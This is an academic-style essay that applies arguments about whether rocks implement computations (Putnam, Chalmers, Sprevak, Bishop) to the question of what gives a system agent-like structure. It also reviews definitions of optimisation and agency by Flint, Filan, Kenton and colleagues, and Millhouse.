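The change adds a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has many possible settings and stays on whichever one is chosen. Most objects probably contain both already (a mark on a rock can serve as a dial), and Sprevak notes that a wristwatch would supply them.

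Suppose the automaton has the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. Let [*i*, *j*] be the physical state in which the clock is at its *i*th reading and the dial is at setting *j*. With the dial at 1, we label [1, 1] as A, [2, 1] as B, [3, 1] as A, and so on. That leaves out C and D, so with the dial at 2, we label [1, 2] as C, [2, 2] as D, [3, 2] as A, [4, 2] as B, and so on. Now every state of the automaton has some physical states assigned to it. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C and gone to D, as the rules require. Stray photons make no difference, because the clock and the dial are reliable. The clock's last reading is a minor problem because nothing comes after it, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states.

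Every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each starting state has only one possible future, which eventually loops. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but unlike the person, it wouldn't have acted differently if things had gone slightly differently.

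### Inputs and a record of them

When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on the input as well as the current state. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses an example from Alan Turing. A wheel with three positions turns 120 degrees every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights when the wheel stops at one of the positions. A clock alone cannot imitate this wheel, because the clock keeps advancing when the brake holds the wheel in place.

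Putnam did not claim that a rock implements automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock may not have the right inputs and outputs. How much this limits his argument depends on what "right" means. Sprevak points out that if we may label inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, we can call any influence on the rock's surface a keystroke, and the requirement rules out almost nothing. If inputs and outputs must be of a particular physical type, the rock does not run Microsoft Word, because it doesn't accept keystrokes or display text.

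Putnam's narrower claim was that any system implements every automaton that shares its input–output behaviour. This is still surprising, because automata that behave identically can work very differently. Chalmers imagines one that outputs zero for every input, and another that tests whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

Putnam's construction doesn't establish even the narrower claim, because it ensures the correct transitions only for the inputs that the system actually received. Chalmers again finds a repair. He adds an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a device that keeps a list of them. Suppose Turing's wheel starts in its first position. The record "off, off" (two seconds without the brake) gets the label "third position", because that is where the wheel would be. The records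 "off" and "off, on" both get the label "second position". Adding the next input to any record produces a longer record whose label is correct, because we chose the labels that way. A dial handles any states that the automaton cannot reach from its starting state.

Any system with an input memory and a dial therefore implements every automaton that shares its input–output behaviour. If the machine that always outputs zero also has a tape recorder and a dial, it implements the test for prime numbers. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for this kind of automaton. Two people who behave the same way would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial.

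Suppose the agent-like structure conjecture defined having agent-like structure as implementing a certain automaton of this kind. Then any system that behaved like that automaton, and also carried a recorder and a dial, would have agent-like structure. A giant lookup table might qualify even without them, since its current position in the table already records every input so far, though Chalmers is unsure about this because any real table is finite. The conjecture would be nearly guaranteed, but only because "structure" would mean little more than behaviour.

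The recorder works because it has far more states than the automaton it imitates. Without spare states, a device can satisfy the conditionals for very few automata. Consider a device with exactly eight states and two possible inputs. An eight-state automaton with two inputs can have any of 8¹⁶, or about 281 trillion, sets of rules. To implement one of them, the device must use each of its states for a different state of the automaton. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match the states and two ways to match the inputs, so the device implements at most 80,640 of these automata, or fewer than one in three billion. These are all the same automaton with its states and inputs renamed. A recorder of two-valued inputs needs more than a million different states after twenty steps.

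### States with separate parts

Chalmers traces the problem to the lack of internal structure in these automata's states. The states of real computers and brains have many interacting parts. He therefore introduces combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components. A rule determines each component's next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical part for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values that the parts could take.

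The input memory cannot meet this last requirement. Suppose the automaton has three components, and we try to imitate it with three physical parts that each keep their own record of inputs. If the parts are in states *a*, *b* and *c* and the input is *I*, they move to *aI*, *bI* and *cI*. The next value of the automaton's first component generally depends on all three current values, but *aI* contains no information about *b* or *c*. If the second part had been in a different state, the first part would still have moved to *aI*, and its label would have been wrong.

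The imitation can be repaired if every part copies the states of all the others, so that all three move to *abcI*. Each part then has a different state for every possible past, and the labels can be chosen correctly. But the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe, within a fraction of a second if it had as many components as a brain. Chalmers argues that any imitation of this kind must grow in the same way, because each part has to carry information about every other part. He concludes that a physically possible system will implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton only if its parts interact as the rules describe.

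This is also his answer to Searle, who used the example of a wall to argue that computation exists only relative to an observer. An observer may choose which of a system's computations to talk about, and every system runs a few trivial ones, such as a single-state automaton. But whether the wall runs the word processor WordStar is a matter of fact, and it almost certainly doesn't.

Chalmers admits that his account is incomplete, because the exploding system satisfies his definition even though he thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation, even if it could exist. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism, so that the same kind of causal process underlies every instance of a transition. He also suggests requiring that the states be causally relevant, which would rule out a tape recorder that never affects the output. He doesn't work out either proposal in detail.

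### What counts as a separate part

Chalmers's definition also requires each component to occupy its own region of space. Without some such condition, we could take "the first component has value 1" to mean any disjunction of states of the whole system, and the components would put no constraint on the system at all. Sprevak makes the same point with arithmetic. A pair of components with values 3 and 1 can be written as the single number 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and factorising 24 recovers the pair. So a machine with structured states and a machine with unstructured ones may be the same machine in different notation. Nearly all of the constraint that structured states add comes from requiring the components to be physically independent.

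Sprevak argues that components do not need separate regions to be independent. A system could store different components in radio waves of different frequencies that pass through the same space. Early computers stored data as pulses that travelled through the same tube of mercury and differed only in their timing. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, in which an item of data moves to a different physical location whenever space is needed. A definition that ruled out these methods would exclude real computers.

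Sprevak also argues that requiring a separate region for each component is not enough to rule out the rock. Each region of a rock is itself a physical system, so by Putnam's argument it goes through the states of any automaton we like. Neighbouring regions affect one another across their shared borders, and we can label what crosses the borders as the inputs and outputs that the automata need. The rock then appears to implement a combinatorial-state automaton, with a separate region for each component.

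This construction covers only what actually happened, but Chalmers requires the rules to hold for every combination of values. Sprevak says that adding this requirement "is not hard" without showing how to do it. The same requirement made the three-part imitation triple in size at every step, and he doesn't explain how his regions would avoid that growth. His argument shows that spatial separation is not enough by itself, but it is less convincing as an argument that rocks satisfy all of Chalmers's conditions together.

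Sprevak also objects that the mapping between physical and abstract states is itself obscure, and may commit us to the existence of mathematical objects. His other objection is that translating a machine into a list of components can lose important distinctions. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a head that controls the computation and a tape that holds the data. In Chalmers's translation, both become entries in one long list that doesn't distinguish control from data. A list that included a planner, a world-model and a representation of goals would also fail to distinguish them, so something outside the list would have to make one of them a representation of goals.

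Sprevak thinks Chalmers is basically right to require independent components, but he calls the requirement a promissory note until somebody explains what independence is. He prefers to explain it by what the components represent. That would be risky for agents, because a theory of agency should itself explain what it takes for something inside a system to represent a goal.

### Whether unused transitions matter

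Bishop accepts that a rock doesn't implement a whole automaton with inputs. He makes the weaker claim that over any finite period every ordinary physical system implements the trace of a given program on a given input, and he thinks a trace is enough. If we know that the brake on Turing's wheel will stay off, the wheel goes from the first position to the second, the third and back to the first, with no branches that a rock would fail to implement.

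Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, that looks only at a red square and reports what it sees, while running a program that supposedly makes it conscious. A second robot, R2, goes through the same sequence of computational states, but generates them from an ordinary physical system under Putnam's mapping. We can turn R1 into R2 by deleting, one at a time, the branches of its program that it never takes while looking at the square. If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, then at some point deleting an unused branch must have changed what the robot experienced. Bishop finds this implausible, so he concludes that the two robots have the same experience, and that if running the program makes R1 conscious, rocks are conscious too. He takes this to refute the view that running a program is enough for consciousness.

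Chalmers objected that R2 is not sensitive to its input and merely acts like a "clockwork toy". Bishop replied by imagining that a fault cuts the link between R1's camera and the memory that stores its images, so that the memory always contains a red square. R1 is then as insensitive to its surroundings as R2. But it is running the same program on the same data as before, so surely its experience hasn't changed.

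The broken robot does not fully support Bishop's argument, because it still has all its unused branches and would report a different colour if someone altered the stored image. Chalmers discusses a similar case. He says that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed still implements an automaton with inputs, as long as we count signals in the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the inputs. This "moves the boundary inward", and at that boundary R1 is still sensitive to its input and R2 is not. Bishop's argument from deletion is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the broken camera.

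Even if Bishop is right about experience, his argument doesn't carry over to agency. It relies on the intuition that what a robot feels now can't depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. We have no such intuition about whether a thermostat regulates temperature. Once a heated room has settled at around 20 degrees, its thermostat turns the heater on one minute and off the next. If we delete its rules for temperatures that never occur, it becomes a timer that alternates between on and off. The timer and the original thermostat do the same thing as long as nothing disturbs the room. But only the thermostat regulates the temperature, because it would respond if someone opened a window.

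### Replacing the inputs and outputs

Requiring real inputs and outputs seems to exclude the pail and the rock easily. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarises his 2009 article on these arguments, which extends the work of Hinckfuss, Putnam, Searle and Chalmers. He discusses the charge that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

His own argument concerns transducers, the parts that convert outside events into internal signals and internal signals into actions, as eyes and muscles do. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, usually allow transducers to vary a great deal, since a person with artificial eyes could have the same mind. Suppose Hinckfuss's pail had an elaborate new set of transducers that turned outside events into disturbances of the water, and the water's states into speech and movement.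 With the right translation, the pail would behave like a person and its inner states would play the right causal roles. So the actual pail differs from a person only in its transducers, which were not supposed to affect whether something has a mind.

The obvious worry is that the transducers would do all the thinking. To turn ripples into sensible answers, they would need something like a table of every relevant state of the water and the right response to it. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a related argument that such examples fail because of computational complexity. But without some limit on what the transducers may do, it isn't enough to say that the pail happens to lack eyes.

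### The rock described as a thermostat

The rock on the hillside has eight hourly states labelled as a "room" and a "heater". It fails Chalmers's test as it stands, because a walker could have kicked it into a state with no label.

Putting a reliable clock inside the rock fixes this. We attach the labels to the clock's readings and let the pattern repeat after the eighth hour. We don't need a dial, because all four combinations of labels come up on the ordinary run. If the clock were at any reading labelled "cold, off", an hour later it would be at one labelled "cold, on", and the same goes for the other transitions. Even a draught now has a physical counterpart. At the fourth hour, when the labels are "warm, off", someone could push the clock forward to the fifth reading, which is labelled "cold, off". The "heater" would come on an hour later, and the "room" would be warm an hour after that,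 as in a real thermostat. So the rock with a clock satisfies the conditionals for an automaton without inputs.

However, a real draught has no such effect on the clock. Nothing in the surroundings moves the clock forward, and a clock that the weather could affect would not be reliable. If we treat draughts as inputs, the thermostat must enter different states with and without a draught, but the clock enters the same state either way.

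An input memory fixes this too. Suppose the rock receives a long scratch in every hour with a draught and a short scratch in every hour without one. After eight hours there are 256 possible patterns of scratches. We can work out what a thermostat would have done in each case and label the pattern accordingly. Under this labelling, the scratched rock responds "correctly" to every possible sequence of draughts. It fails if we require physical heat as an output, because it doesn't warm anything, but it passes if we consider only its inner states.

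The scratched rock lacks separate parts. The thermostat's heater and room affect each other, and each could be in either of its states regardless of the other's. In the scratched rock, "heater on" and "room warm" both label the whole pattern of scratches, so one can't be changed without changing the other. An engineer could build two parts that copy each other's records every hour, as in Chalmers's exploding system. The records would double in length at each step, so after 100 steps they would be about 10³⁰ times as long. But after the seven steps of a single day on the hillside they would be only about 128 times as long, which is feasible. Chalmers's argument from size therefore rules out long-running imitations of complex systems, but not short imitations of simple ones. Excluding those would require his uniform mechanism or something like it. An ordinary rock still wouldn't qualify as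 an imitation, because its parts don't keep records of one another.

### Comparing the two arguments

The argument that any system can be described as an agent had six premises, and most of them have counterparts in Putnam's argument.

| Premise about agents | Counterpart for programs |
|---|---|
| 1. Fitting the definition under one carving is enough | One suitable mapping is enough |
| 2. Any ranking of outcomes can be the goal | None, because an automaton need not have a goal |
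| 3. Any region can be the agent | Not needed for an automaton without inputs or separate parts |
| 4. Any collection of physical states can be one value | The same premise, used to define *a* and *b* |
| 5. Matching what actually happened is enough | The same premise, since one trace is enough |
| 6. Some carving always matches what happened | Putnam's construction, for objects that never repeat a state |

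Chalmers rejects premise 5, and when that isn't enough, he requires the system to have separate parts, which restricts how it can be labelled and divided. He doesn't need to restrict the choice of goals, because in Putnam's argument someone names an automaton first and then looks for labels that fit. In the argument about agents, however, one can choose the goal as well as the labels after seeing what the system did.

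Even when a system really does implement an automaton, a related question remains about what it computes. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates whether a physical system has a certain computational structure from what it computes, and argues that triviality can threaten either one. The thermostat's four states follow one another in a fixed cycle, as do the four states of British traffic lights (red, red and amber, green, amber). A clock that implements one cycle implements the other equally well, and its transitions don't determine whether it is about temperature or traffic.

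The results of the computational debate apply directly to agents if being an agent means running a certain kind of program. People who define agent-like structure as a world-model, a planner and a representation of goals hold roughly this view. Such a structure is naturally described as a combinatorial-state automaton, in which the planner receives information from the world-model and the goals and would have produced a different plan if either had been different. A rock doesn't have this structure, for the same reasons that it doesn't run WordStar. The unsolved problems also apply, so a defender of the conjecture still needs to explain what makes the planner a separate part.

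If being an agent means steering the world towards certain outcomes, the results help much less. A controller with the policy "always leave the heater off" can have a real sensor and a separate switch, and its rule holds at every temperature. It implements its very simple program, so Chalmers's tests don't exclude it or the goal chosen to fit its behaviour. The debate about programs cannot settle which outcomes can count as goals, because that question doesn't arise for programs.

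In another respect, steering is easier to test for than computation. Whether something runs a program depends on how we map its states to abstract ones, but a room's temperature is a physical quantity that anyone can measure. If the goal is to keep an actual room near 20 degrees, we can chill the room and see whether the rock does anything to warm it, however we label the rock's states.

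## Requiring that the steering survive disturbance

Requiring a system to pass a test like the chilled room means rejecting premise 5, which says that a description only has to match what actually happened. Chalmers placed conditions of this kind on programs, and several people have proposed similar ones for agents. These proposals broadly require that an agent would reach its goal from many starting points and despite interference.

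### Basins and targets

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set to some configuration in a smaller set, even if something disturbs it along the way. The large set is the basin of attraction and the smaller one is the target set. Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems, such as a building site together with its builders. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it.

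Another of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by adjusting a guess in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable they were using was changed. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, which is slightly too broad, because with the code he prints, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414 and a guess of 0 never moves.

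Suppose a ball sits on one of fifteen squares in a row, and a bowl covers the middle eleven. Each second, a ball inside the bowl moves one square towards the lowest point, in the centre, while a ball on the flat squares outside stays where it is. The basin has eleven squares and the target has one, so the ratio of basin to target is eleven. If we push the ball three squares up the side from the centre, it returns in three seconds, but if we push it over the rim, it stays outside.

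The table gives the same count for some other systems. The thermostats are in the heated room with twenty states, which we assume stays between 15 and 24 degrees. The falling rock drops straight down through a grid of ten heights and ten positions along the ground. For the last row, we assume that the rock on the hillside repeats its eight-hour day.

| System | Starting states | States it ends up in | Ratio |
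|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Falling rock | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Working thermostat | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Thermostat with crossed wires | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Dead thermostat (heater always off) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Rock described as a thermostat | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The rock described as a thermostat fails because its possible configurations never narrow to a smaller set. Adding a clock was enough to satisfy Chalmers's conditionals for simple automata, but it doesn't help here, because the clock keeps going through all its readings. Labelling the first reading "far from the goal", the second "nearer" and all the later ones "arrived" doesn't create a target either, because Flint counts physical configurations, and "arrived" would cover nearly the whole basin. He likewise rejects the universe as a whole, because although it is heading towards disorder, almost all of its possible configurations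 are disordered already.

The definition also excludes goals fitted to a single run. If we call the result of thirty coin tosses the coin's goal and then toss it thirty more times, we will get a different result. Flint's example is a set of moving billiard balls. If we move one of them a few inches, they will probably come to rest in different places, so their final arrangement was not a target. *Defining optimization* calls such goals "trivial optimization targets" and does not consider them a serious challenge to a definition of optimisation.

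But anything that settles into a stable state meets this requirement. The thermostat with crossed wires heats a warm room to 24 degrees and lets a cool one fall to 15, as reliably as the working thermostat keeps the room near 20. The dead thermostat has the best ratio in the table. In dynamical systems theory, a target set of this kind is called an attractor, and attractors are very common. *Defining optimization* lists them as "boring optimization", since most people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive.

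The verdicts also depend on which variables we count. Flint says that the billiard table has no robust dimensions. That seems right if a configuration consists only of the balls' positions. But if it also includes their speeds, then "everything at rest" is a small target, and the balls reach it however we nudge them. If we instead tracked every atom of a closed system, even the ball in the bowl would not converge, because friction turns its motion into heat, and the exact pattern of that heat depends on where the ball started.

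### How much disturbance, and of what kind

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, but calls it a weak one. He compares it with a valley that also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If we put a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, but a sufficiently intelligent robot lifts the ball over. For Flint, the two systems differ in degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance each can withstand and how large those disturbances can be.

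This requirement separates the two thermostats better than the ratio does. If the temperature outside drops to 5 degrees, a real room with a dead thermostat will cool towards 5 degrees, while a room with a working thermostat and a good heater will stay near 20. But a system that is more like an agent is not always more robust. For example, a robot has many small parts whose failure would stop it, while a ball has almost none.

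A small change to a robot can also redirect it. If we alter a few memory cells, the robot will carry the ball to the top of the valley just as persistently. No microscopic change to the ball would redirect it this way. Flint calls this property retargetability and thinks it may point to something like the concept of an agent.

Flint doesn't try to say which part of an optimising system is the agent, because he thinks the question often has no answer. A tree, for example, grows back after someone cuts off its branches, but it doesn't have one part that optimises and another that is optimised. Flint avoids the problem of free boundaries by not drawing one inside the system. This is reasonable for a theory of optimisation but leaves a theory of agents incomplete.

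A review of Flint's essay argues that its account leaves out learning. On this view, an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl would not qualify, because it learns nothing. A definition that ignored learning would put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as AI, although they need very different solutions.

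### Filan's bottle cap

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues that effects alone do not identify an optimiser. He objects to definitions under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The lid on a bottle of water would then count as optimising the amount of water in the bottle, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks the lid is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

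One could reply, following Yudkowsky, that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the lid than any that mentions a goal. Filan is uneasy about this because he thinks a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimiser. He therefore adds his liver as a second example. It is hard to describe, and without it he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, his liver could do hardly anything else that would make him much richer, but it is not optimising his bank balance.

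Flint says the lid fails his definition because the target (the water is in the bottle) is no smaller than the basin, and spilled water doesn't tend to return to the bottle. This seems right. His answer about the liver is less satisfying. He says that a person trying to make money, together with the economy, is an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. But we usually do want to say that the person is trying to make money and the liver isn't.

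Filan later found that comparing a system with its absence can also miss a system that is optimizing. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which someone acts on her own decision, but something else would have made her do the same thing if she had decided otherwise. In the heated room, suppose a backup thermostat takes over whenever the main one stops working. Removing the main thermostat would then make no difference to the temperature, even though it is clearly the one regulating it.

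Filan concludes that a definition of optimisation should involve the internal details of the algorithm. He recognises gradient ascent as optimisation because he can see that each step improves the result a little. He wants to be able to identify an optimiser from its code without running it, since avoiding dangerous optimisers is one of the main reasons to want a definition. When he reviewed the post later, he knew of no definition that met this standard.

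This is a sensible aim for AI safety, but such a definition wouldn't work in the behaviour clause of the agent-like structure conjecture. If a system had to contain a search process before its behaviour counted as agent-like, part of the conjecture would be true by definition. The conjecture needs a condition on behaviour that is strict enough to exclude lids and bowls but doesn't refer to the system's internal structure.

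### Bombs, viruses and spreading species

Commenters on Wentworth's post about the conjecture looked for systems that steer distant parts of the world without a world-model or a planner. One suggested a black hole, which pulls things into a small region but is mostly vacuum. Another suggested a nuclear bomb, a virus that leaves a whole population coughing, and a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an undisclosed security flaw to take over other computers.

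The bomb might not reach a small target, since a city can be rubble in a great many ways. Another reply was that the bomb succeeds by brute force and does the same thing whatever its surroundings. The conjecture could therefore require a system's actions to be specific to its starting situation. This would also exclude the dead thermostat, because it leaves the heater off at every temperature. It wouldn't exclude the ball in the bowl, which rolls left or right depending on where it starts.

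The replies about the virus and the computer relied on opposition from people, who develop immunity or invent vaccines against the virus and patch the security flaw the computer exploits. An agent with a world-model and a planner could then look for another flaw, but the computer has only one method. This requirement also excludes the ball, since a low wall across the bowl can stop it. One commenter suggested that the right example was a thermostat that could hold its temperature while a hostile civilisation tried to cool the room. An ordinary thermostat only has to deal with the weather, which it can do by comparing the temperature with the number 20.

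Another reply was that almost no initial state of a computer contains a script that exploits an unknown flaw, so perhaps we should treat the programmer, who does have a world-model, as part of the system. The commenter who had proposed the case objected that almost no arrangement of the programmer's atoms forms a programmer either, and that a script is much simpler than a person. This objection looks essentially correct, because dismissing a system for being improbable would mean dismissing every agent.

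The hardest case was an animal species that spreads across new territory and changes it, while adapting by natural selection. Its responses depend on local conditions, and it overcomes varied opposition over many generations. One commenter replied that DNA holds a sort of world-model and that selection is a sort of very short-sighted planning, but suspected that these might be the wrong concepts.

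The proposer then described a computer that sends out simple robots each day and copies the ones that performed best. This process optimises, but it is hard to find a world-model or a planner in it. To speed it up, the computer could learn to predict how each design would perform and search for designs it predicts will do well. It would then have an obvious world-model and planner. If this is typical, robust steering alone doesn't guarantee agent-like structure, and the structure appears when the steering also has to be fast.

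### Changing what actions do

So far, the disturbances have mostly changed the state of the world or put an obstacle in the way. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose changing the consequences of a system's actions instead. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy in response to such a change. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

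Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experiment then goes like this:

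1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The best choice is now left. If the mouse switches, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
2. Put the cheese back, and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way. If it switches again, its policy also depends on the ice.
3. Repeat the change to the ice, but arrange for the mouse's position to have no effect on whether it gets the cheese. If it no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
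4. Repeat the change to the cheese, but disconnect the mouse's choice from where it goes. If it no longer adapts, its earlier changes were responses to the consequences of its choice.

If the mouse responds in all these ways, its choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal. This test improves on those that take a goal as an input, because we learn the goal from the experiment. A robot whose motors run on random numbers would keep twitching in the same way whatever effect the twitches had, so it has no goal.

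More surprisingly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. Suppose someone rewires the heated room so that it cools when the switch is on and warms when the switch is off. The thermostat still switches on below 20 degrees and off above 20, so a cool room gets colder until it reaches 15 and a warm room heats up to 24. The thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt to the change. But its designers would presumably have built it differently if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent on this definition. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Once training stops and the policy is fixed, the program generally no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

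Kenton and colleagues think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But if the creation process counts, almost any useful object can become part of an agent. If a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. The same is true of Filan's bottle lid and its manufacturer. It seems more natural to call the plumber and the manufacturer the agents.

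Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always respond optimally, and the experimenter must be able to change every relevant mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. When a human and a robot share a goal, which breaks one of the assumptions, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

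The procedure also starts from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. It identifies the mouse's position as its goal if the list leaves out the cheese, and as a decision if the list leaves out the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are included, and that describing a system more coarsely may affect whether the procedure finds an agent. This does not settle whether agency itself is relative to the choice of variables.

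MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that someone also has to choose whether to label each variable as an ordinary variable or a mechanism, which is a rule for how an ordinary variable depends on others. Suppose a better thermostat has a sensor that detects whether the heater is heating or cooling, and reverses its switch to match. We could say that it changes its rule when the wiring changes, which would make it an agent. We could also say that the same device follows one longer, fixed rule with two inputs.

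Kenton and colleagues advise choosing only variables that we know how to measure and change. The "heater" in the rock on the hillside is not such a variable. To switch it on at the first hour while keeping the "room" cold, we would have to move the rock from s1 to s2 or s6, and nobody knows how to do that. But this is advice about good modelling, and the theorem takes the variables as given.

### Who chooses the disturbances

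The test also requires choosing which disturbances count, and that choice can be gerrymandered too. A list of rain, frost and a gentle kick would let the rock on the hillside count as an agent with the goal of staying there. The bottle lid passes if the list contains only shaking the bottle and turning it upside down. Someone who wants to deny that humans are agents could list a fire at 500 degrees, which a rock would survive better than a human.

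The size of a basin is just as easy to inflate. A commenter on Flint's essay noted that we can add dummy variables that always reset to zero after each step. If we add ten such on-off switches to the ball in the bowl, the basin grows from 11 states to 11,264, while the target still has only one. This makes the ball seem far more impressive, although the ball itself hasn't changed. The commenter suggested choosing the variables by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler descriptions.

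One answer is to count only the disturbances that occur where the system is. This prevents some abuses, but it makes agency depend too much on location. A thermostat in a perfectly insulated room would have no temperature disturbances to correct, and it would be odd if moving it there stopped it from being a regulator.

A better answer is to fix the list before anyone proposes labels or goals, and to use the same list for every system under comparison. The order matters for the same reason it does in drawing voting districts, where a mapmaker who doesn't yet know how anyone votes can still draw strange districts but can't design them to produce a chosen result. The setting in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* already works this way, since every policy faces the same environments. Altair suggests weighting those environments based on something like the length of their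 descriptions, and adds that the probabilities should be ones an agent could reasonably anticipate.

If rocks and thermostats are tested against the same list of disturbances, a single draught is enough to exclude the ordinary rock as a thermostat, because the rock does not respond to it. The defender could remove draughts from the list, but would then have to remove them for real thermostats too, and the list would obviously no longer have much to do with regulating temperature.

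Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, equipped with manufacturing arms and determined to stay on its bottle. It would stay on in every situation in which an ordinary cap does, and in many others. The superintelligent cap does at least as well however we weigh the situations, so nobody can gerrymander this ranking by changing the weights. Someone could still hide the difference by listing only situations in which both caps stay on. This method also can't rank a rock against a human, because each survives things that the other doesn't.

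For those cases we need the weights, but weights based on length of description depend on the language used. "The room gets colder" is short in English, but the same description might be very long in a language that has a single word for "s1, s2, s5 or s6" and no word for temperature.

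## Limiting the complexity of the interpretation

If a description must still hold when the system is disturbed, an ordinary rock can't count as a thermostat, but a rock whose scratches record every draught still can. That rock only stores the record. Whoever chose the labels worked out how a thermostat would respond to each possible record and built those responses into the map from physical states to labels.

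A natural response is to give complicated interpretations less weight than simple ones. This means rejecting the unrestricted form of premise 4, which lets any collection of physical states serve as one value of a variable.

### Rules and lists

In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller describes a vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5- and 10-cent coins. It has three states: empty, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. Following Godfrey-Smith, he then replaces the machine with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped into the bucket puts the water into a new state, and a device at the surface translates the ripples into "nothing", "Coke" or "Coke and change". Each of the machine's three states now corresponds to a list of water states. Up to the third coin, the water has fifteen possible states, and "empty" means "the first, or the fifth, or the sixth, or the seventh, or the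 eighth, or the ninth". The lists grow with every coin, and by the twentieth they contain 2,097,151 states in total.

Schiller points out that a real machine's states are also disjunctions. A switch's atoms are arranged a little differently each time it is on the left. But "the switch is on the left" covers all of these arrangements, including those that haven't happened yet, whereas somebody has to extend the bucket's lists coin by coin. Schiller warns that we need a non-arbitrary reason to hold maps to a stricter standard. The difference between a rule and a growing list might be such a reason.

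Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language, makes this difference precise. If the language is a programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists.

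The same is true of labels. Suppose a meter distinguishes 1,024 voltages, and we label each one 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labellings. The rule "high voltage means 1" describes one of them in a few words, while a complete list of labels takes 1,024 bits. Nearly all the other labellings need a description almost as long as the complete list, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ can be described in 900 bits or fewer.

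A list made afterwards is also useless for prediction. *Computation in Context* gives the example of a robot on an obstacle course. If we can group the robot's states however we like, it counts as running some path-finding program that leads along whichever path it takes. We could not have used this fact to predict the path.

### Millhouse's simplicity criterion

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) proposes a formal way to penalize complex interpretations. In Millhouse's account, an interpretation of a physical system *P* as an abstract machine *M* consists of two functions. One maps states of *P* to states of *M*, and the other maps inputs of *M* to interventions someone could make on *P*. As in Chalmers's account, the interpretation must also get the counterfactuals right. Millhouse measures its complexity, *K*(*I*), as the length of the shortest program that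 computes both functions. Williams explains this as the minimum information needed to use *P* as a machine of that kind. *P* more genuinely implements one machine than another if its simplest interpretation as the first is simpler than its simplest interpretation as the second.

For a memory chip, the first function maps high voltage to 1 and the second maps each input to the pins to raise, and neither function gets longer as the chip runs.

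The rock meets this criterion better than one might expect. If it contains a reliable clock, the map can be a short program. The thermostat labels repeat every four hours, so the program only has to read the clock, divide the hour by four and look up the label for the remainder. It seems right to accept this map, because a machine that cycles through four states without any inputs is hardly more than a clock.

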